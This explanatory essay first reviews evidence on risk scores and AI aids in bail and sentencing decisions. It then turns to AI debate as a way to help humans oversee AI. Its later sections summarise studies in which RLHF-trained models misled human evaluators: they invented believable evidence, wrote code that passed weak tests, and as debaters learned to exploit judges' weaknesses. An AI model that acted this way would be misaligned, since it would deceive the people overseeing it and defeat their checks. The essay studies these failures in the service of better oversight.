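Who had to pay bail changed slightly, though the totals don't show it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation. The judge's decision matched it in 70 percent of cases without the printout and 75.5 percent with it. In most disagreements, the PSA recommended bail and the judge released the person without it.

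### Mistakes that nobody can observe

More agreement with the PSA is an improvement only if the PSA is right. To find out, researchers would need to count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and demanding bail from someone who would not have committed one without it. Court records show only the first kind, because nobody knows how a person who faced bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

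Random assignment avoids part of this problem. In the hypothetical example below, a judge handles two groups of 100 people and sees the score only for the second group. "Released" means released on a signature bond.

| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested (wrong) | 19 | 15 | −4 |
| Released and not rearrested (right) | 56 | 60 | +4 |
| Faced bail, would have been rearrested if released (right) | ? | ? | +4 |
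| Faced bail, would not have been rearrested if released (wrong) | ? | ? | −4 |

Because the groups were formed at random, about the same number of people in each, N, would stay out of trouble if released. The second group therefore had 4 fewer unnecessary bail demands than the first (N − 60 rather than N − 56), whatever the value of N, and 8 fewer mistakes in total.

Imai and colleagues also published counts that allow the same calculation for new crimes. Without the PSA, 211 people who got a signature bond committed a new crime and 494 did not. With it, the figures were 202 and 503. The calculation gives about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases, plus or minus roughly 7. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and a more refined method, also found no significant improvement. These data make a large benefit unlikely, but they can't rule out a gain of a few cases in a hundred.

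### The judge against the score alone

The PSA never made decisions by itself in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. But they had useful evidence from 357 cases in which the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, because the records show how those people behaved.

If the judge had followed the PSA every time, he or she would have set bail in about 36 percent of cases instead of 25 percent. More of the bail would have been unnecessary, especially for non-white arrestees. Following the PSA would not have detectably reduced the number of released people who went on to offend.

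Whether the judge did better overall depends on ℓ, which is how bad an unnecessary bail demand is relative to a release that leads to a crime. For new crimes, the judge alone did better if ℓ is at least 1.78. Below that, the data were inconclusive, and no value of ℓ between 0.01 and 100 favoured the PSA. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues put the threshold for violent crime at only 0.35. Someone who cares much more about preventing crime than about avoiding needless bail may therefore be unable to tell from these figures whether to prefer the judge.

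The researchers also had Llama 3, a language model, decide the same cases. It imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. But Llama 3 is an old model by 2026 standards, and it was given only twelve facts about each person, while the judge had the police account and whatever the lawyers said. The result is therefore not much of a guide to how a newer model would do with the whole file.

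### Why the final results showed no effect on crime

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of the complete trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The 1,891 cases were about 40 percent of that trial. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 percent when it was not. But 28 percent of people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

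Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County, where people rated high risk for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people rated low risk. The other is that bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not if they had to pay bail.

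The second explanation also undermines the table of right and wrong decisions. The table counts bail as right whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if they would also have offended after paying bail. If bail changes the behaviour of only 5 people in 100, most of these "right" decisions prevented no offence, and a judge could become better at spotting risky people without making anyone safer.

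### Sentencing in Virginia

Better predictions also don't help if judges have good reasons not to act on them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies a tool that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud felonies. The tool predicted whether they would be convicted of another felony within three years. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of prison or jail, so a ticked box on their paperwork recommended an alternative punishment.

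Judges took the recommendation into account but often overrode it. In the 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just on either side of the cut-off, who were almost equally risky. Those recommended for an alternative punishment were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Yet fewer than half of all the people who got this recommendation received an alternative punishment. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores. The overall incarceration rate did not change, and the researchers detected no change in reoffending.

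The tool's weak predictions are part of the reason. In the published article's online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac report that if one picks at random a person who reoffended and a person who did not, the first has the higher score 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A more complex model that used many more facts about each person reached only 59.1 percent, so a better formula would not have helped much.

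Judges also departed from the scores in consistent ways. The table converts the appendix's estimates into percentages. The first column compares people with the same risk score, and the second compares people who also had the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines and the same judge. Both comparisons hold the other characteristics in the table constant.

| Defendant | Same risk score | Same score, guideline sentence and judge |
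|---|---|---|
| Young | 25% shorter sentence | 23% shorter |
| Black | 27% longer | 12% longer |
| Female | 17% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter | 7% shorter |

Young people reoffend more often, so a judge who cared only about preventing crime would not give them shorter sentences. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. In the working paper's simulations, following the tool strictly would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. Judges sometimes overrode the tool, and the actual rise was 4 points. These overrides were errors if judged only on predicting crime, but many of them may have been the fairest decisions in the data.

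That defence doesn't cover the longer sentences for Black defendants. Some of the 12 percent gap might reflect facts that the researchers couldn't see, but race is no reason for a longer sentence. The same freedom that let judges be lenient with young defendants also let them treat Black defendants more harshly. The working paper found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps across the state, but the gaps did widen in the courts that responded to it most.

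If judges are deliberately lenient with some high-risk people, that complicates the case for replacing judges with algorithms. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm's detention decisions cut crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people. Part of that gain would then come from overruling judges' moral views rather than correcting their predictions.

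### A recommendation without a new prediction

Kentucky provides a rare chance to separate the effect of an algorithm's predictions from the effect of the recommendations attached to them. Judges there already saw each person's risk category when a new law, in June 2011, recommended releasing people at low or moderate risk without money bail, and the predictions stayed the same. In the months before the law, 90 percent of cases fell into those two categories, but judges waived money bail in only 32 percent of them.

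Albright compared cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. For cases just below the line, the recommendation increased decisions without money bail by about 50 percent. Since judges had learned nothing new about anyone's risk, she argues that the recommendation changed their decisions by letting them share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. People can see that a release was a mistake if the defendant then commits a crime, but they can't see when a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

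Evidence from Virginia gives this idea some support. The state's separate risk tool for sex offences could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences became shorter overall after courts adopted it, perhaps because a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. But the Kentucky judges may also have taken the law as guidance on how much risk the public was willing to accept, which would be closer to moral deference than to self-protection. The bail records look the same under either explanation.

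The recommendation widened a racial gap by helping white defendants more than Black defendants with the same scores. Albright attributes most of the widening to differences between judges, since those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

The effect on pretrial detention was also smaller than the 50 percent figure suggests. In a 2018 brief, Stevenson and Doleac report that the share of low- and moderate-risk people released before trial rose only from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool. Many people who no longer had to pay bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway.

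### When people and AI do better together

None of these tools clearly improved on what judges did without them. Dyevre's 2026 review, *Man and Machine*, likewise concludes that AI aids have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The same may be true outside the courts. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

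This is a demanding comparison. If a doctor is right in 70 cases out of 100, an AI system in 80, and the doctor with the system in 76, the system has helped the doctor, but patients would do better with the system alone. Where the law requires a human decision, as it usually does in court, it is more useful to ask whether judges improve on their own earlier performance. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few of them tested modern chatbots.

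According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the study's senior author works, combinations of people and AI did best on tasks that involved creating something and on tasks where people outperformed the AI. The PSA produced no detectable gain in Dane County, although by that pattern it should have been a promising case, since the judge there seems to have been at least as good as the score.

A person and a machine together can outperform either alone only if the person follows the machine when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Automation bias is a failure to override wrong recommendations. The judges in Dane County and Virginia overrode their tools a great deal, although judges are often said to be at risk of this bias. Choosing which recommendations to reject seems to be the harder skill, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the PSA made the judge better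 at it.

Combining human and AI judgment has worked better in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and models made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. A risk score, by contrast, may give a judge little information that is not already in the case file.

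### Draft rulings by language models

A language model can give a judge a full ruling with reasons, not just a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, and judges assessed their written decisions. The best ones, notably those from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, looked professionally drafted. But the models' decisions named the wrong panel of judges, left out parts of the reasoning and cited legal provisions that did not exist.

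Newer models probably make fewer such errors, and the exam did not test how judges would use a draft in a real case. Still, a polished draft could make automation bias more likely than a risk score does. Rejecting a draft takes more work than rejecting a score, because the judge has to find the flaw and write something better instead of just making a different decision. The draft will also contain a moral judgment about how much risk is too much, perhaps in a single phrase such as "the defendant poses an unacceptable danger", and a busy judge could sign it without noticing that judgment.

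## AI debate as an aid to human oversight of AI

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If people approve flawed answers during training, the mistake can affect everyone who uses the system. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the main reason for relying on human ratings: human values are too complicated to write down as rules, but people can often say which of two answers is better.

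People overseeing AI can misjudge its answers. Deciding whether an injury was medical malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and designing the best transit system for a city involves more considerations than anyone can work through. People also have biases, and a model trained on their ratings may learn what they approve of instead of what is true. Irving and Askell therefore argue that safe AI depends partly on how people reason, which researchers can learn only by experiment. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add that the speed, scale and opacity of AI systems make them very hard to supervise. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people judge AI work that is too hard or too long for them to check unaided.

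### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for human approval makes it better or only more convincing. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, and could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

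| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. After training, the reading model invented more believable evidence and kept its arguments consistent. Before training, it had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

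These results may not hold for ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the three experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their counter-evidence is not comprehensive.

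The programming result would be hard to generalise even without bugs. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings for that task, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, which it can do without solving the whole problem. The reading passages were about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, too long to read carefully in three minutes. But people who rate AI answers are often in a hurry too, and the experiment shows how badly they can do when an answer comes with a fluent argument and they have no time to check it.

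### How debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving the evaluator a second AI system that has an incentive to point out the first one's mistakes. Two models get the same question and argue for opposite answers. In a typical version, both models write an argument in each round after reading the earlier rounds. After about three rounds, a judge who knows less than the models reads the transcript and picks an answer. If developers use the debate for training, they reward the model whose answer the judge picked.

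Irving and Askell give the example of a traveller choosing where to go on holiday. One model recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can check both. She also doesn't have to hear every argument about Bali. If the first model debates well, it will have chosen the objection most likely to win, so that objection's failure is some evidence that the others would have failed too.

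Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. However, an ordinary chatbot isn't assigned wrong answers to defend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compare debate with a version of consultancy in which the model isn't forced to defend a wrong answer.

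### Whether truth is easier to defend

Debate depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and Askell illustrate this with a game in which two players see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One player tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. Both can mark and describe parts of the picture, and at the end each can reveal a single pixel. In informal trials, the honest player usually won by pressing the liar about smaller and smaller areas until one pixel was enough to expose the lie. An AI system might lie better than a person, since people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly.

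The assumption fails if the judge has nothing to check, as when two models argue about a coin toss that only they saw. It can also fail if the judge misunderstands the question. In another informal trial, about theoretical computer science, a layperson believed the lying expert because of a misunderstanding that the honest expert never noticed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a debate may become too long or too sophisticated for any person to follow.

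The judge's biases may be the most serious problem. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to reconsider could become less biased, because each debater gains by exposing errors that help its opponent. But a judge who enjoys having her prejudices confirmed would reward debaters for doing so, and training would make them good at it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, and they don't know whether most people are above it.

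Evidence from one-sided persuasion is only moderately encouraging. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that if models can persuade people both for and against the same claim, their success can't depend much on the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when AI systems made the arguments than when people did, and the paper suggests the advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. However, nobody answered the persuader in those conversations, which is the problem debate is meant to solve.

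### Judges who could not see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first clear success with AI debaters. Earlier experiments had found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters science-fiction stories that the judges could not see, and asked the judges two-choice questions about them. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

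Human judges answered 60 percent of the questions correctly without help, 78 percent with a consultant and 88 percent with a debate. They were also better calibrated after debates, and if anything slightly underconfident. Letting judges question the debaters did not affect their accuracy, which is surprising, because questions should let judges direct the debate to whatever they are unsure about. When judges went wrong after a debate, the model defending the true answer had most often argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

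The researchers made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where the extra persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones. The finding supports Wen and colleagues' general worry without relying on their disputed training runs.

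But the judges were unusually well placed, because they had no prior opinions about an obscure story and could trust the verified quotations completely. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotations, a lying debater could have made up a different story. The debaters' only planned advantage was access to the text, whereas future AI systems may also reason better than their judges. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, AI judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had no text hidden from the judges.

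### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had strong views. From 650 candidates they selected 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge whether factual claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisors that could cite sources, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind. (The researchers also used claims about climate change, but tested those only on AI judges.)

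| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate also improved the judges' Brier scores, from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened them from 0.266 to 0.335. Someone who answered "50 percent" every time would score 0.25, so the judges started out slightly worse than that baseline and were only slightly better than it after a debate.

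Sceptical judges gained 7 percentage points from debate, as much as mainstream judges did. They also did fairly well with a consultant, so debate's lead over consultancy in that group was only 4.7 points and could be due to chance. Someone who is wrong about vaccines in general can still be right about a specific question such as cloth masks, and the sceptics' first answers were almost as accurate as everyone else's. This is therefore a weaker test of mistaken beliefs than it seems.

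Debate's advantage over consultancy seems to have come mainly from leading fewer people to abandon a right answer. Among people who were initially right but had low confidence, 12 percent switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 41 percent after a consultancy. Among those who were right and highly confident, 13 percent switched after a debate and 27 percent after a consultancy. The differences were much less clear among people who were initially wrong, and none was statistically significant. Of those who were wrong and highly confident, 33 percent switched to the right answer after a debate and 42 percent after a consultancy, while debate did slightly better among the less confident.

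The published counts also show how much depends on the consultant's being wrong half the time. When the consultant argued for the true answer, judges ended up right in about 84 percent of sessions, and when it argued for the false one, in about 37 percent. If an advisor is right a share q of the time and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy will be

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

This exceeds the 70 percent that judges achieved with debate once q is above about 0.7. Many chatbots are more reliable than that on factual questions, so a person who wants quick answers may do better with one good advisor than with two that argue. But oversight is meant to catch the cases in which the AI is wrong, and in those cases judges with a single advisor were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

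### A larger test in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with human judges. It used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built working supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific claims, one true and one false. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely lost interest after exploratory research. After reading a debate about the specific claims, or questioning a consultant, participants chose again.

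Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among the 92 people who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among the 80 who had a consultant. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so people simply guessing again could explain some of its gain, but not a rise to 57.6 percent. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did, even though their accuracy did not improve.

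Debates produced a gain because 19 people corrected a mistake, while only 4 gave up a correct answer. After consultancy, 16 people corrected a mistake and 18 gave up a correct answer. Among those who started out wrong, a slightly larger share corrected their answer after consultancy (41 percent) than after debate (35 percent). As with the COVID-19 claims, the two methods differed more in how many people gave up a correct answer.

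Among people with a mistaken general belief, accuracy on the specific claims rose from 20 to 44 percent after a debate, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. With only 45 people in this group, the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A debate may therefore make an overseer who starts with a mistaken belief about the subject much more accurate, but the overseer may still approve the wrong answer more often than the right one.

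Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, which raised accuracy from 43 to 63 percent. Giving confident judges' votes more weight raised it to 65 percent, the best result in the study. But groups in which most members held the mistaken general belief were right only 42 percent of the time, or 44 percent with weighted votes. Voting can cancel out scattered mistakes but does little to correct one that most of the judges share. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

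Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, and they were right 58 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that debate's benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was indistinguishable from guessing. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

None of these experiments trained debaters to win over the human judges, as developers would if they used debate to train AI systems. Carro and colleagues describe recent work that used AI judges instead of people. In one study, debate training made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, it reduced a model's tendency to earn rewards without doing the task properly. Nobody knows whether the improvement or the exploitation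 would be greater with human judges, whose weaknesses differ from those of an AI judge.

### Questions without an answer key

The human judges in these studies all faced questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to score the judges. Carro and colleagues left out politically divisive questions for this reason, noting that a debate might change people's minds on such questions without improving their judgment. Irving and Askell see the same difficulty in debate research as a whole, since debate would be most valuable where there is no other source of truth. If developers had the right answers, they could train a model on them directly.

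Debate's ability to bring out omitted facts should carry over to politics. If a landlords' chatbot gave a voter only facts that counted against a rent cap, all of them true, an opposing debater would gain by supplying the missing ones, and she could check both sides' claims against the official guide. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that debate would protect her best where she already had the facts right.

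The step from the facts to a verdict is harder to defend. No verified quotation can show how much a current tenant's security matters compared with the interests of someone who will need a flat in five years. A debater arguing to win will look for whatever the voter already cares about, so if she is thinking only of her own lease, it will probably talk about her lease. On a factual question, the researchers would see her accuracy fall, but here they couldn't tell whether the debate had corrected her bias or exploited it, because she would be confident and have a well-argued position either way.

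The debaters may also disagree only about whose interests should come first, which leaves no lie to expose. One position may be better and have better arguments, but the voter will find them better only if she already gives the competing interests roughly the right weight. The assumption that lies are hard to defend doesn't help her weigh those interests.

Irving and Askell suggest a partial test that doesn't require knowing all the right answers. In one experiment, researchers sent employers otherwise identical résumés with names that sounded either white or African American, and the name affected who got a reply. Most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, even though nobody can say which applicant deserved the job. Experimenters could show judges a debate about each résumé and see whether the name then has less effect on their decisions. The same kind of consistency test would work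 for debates about ballot measures.

Irving and Askell also hope to find or train people who are especially good at judging debates, as researchers have done with forecasters. These people could prove their skill on questions with known answers and then judge questions whose answers are unknown. This would work only if the skill carries over, which Irving and Askell say nobody has established. I don't expect much of it to carry over to moral questions. Weighing the interests of current tenants against those of future tenants takes a different skill from the attention to evidence needed to spot a false claim about masks. Even professional philosophers changed their verdicts on moral dilemmas when the order of the cases changed.

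Irving and Askell suggest that when people still disagree after careful thought, an AI system should choose an action that is reasonable on all the competing views, or wait while people deliberate further. Waiting is sensible before a decision that might be catastrophic, but it is less neutral for a rent measure, because it keeps the current law, which already favours one side.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes replacing debate with something closer to mediation, though it concedes that dishonest models could abuse this method as easily as they could abuse debate. Honest models might be more useful to a voter considering a rent cap than two opponents trying to win. They could tell her, for example, that both sides expect the cap to reduce building slightly but disagree about whether that is acceptable if it lets current tenants stay. Researchers could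 then ask her to explain the other side's position to someone who holds it. That person could say whether she had it right, which would let researchers check at least this part of her judgment.
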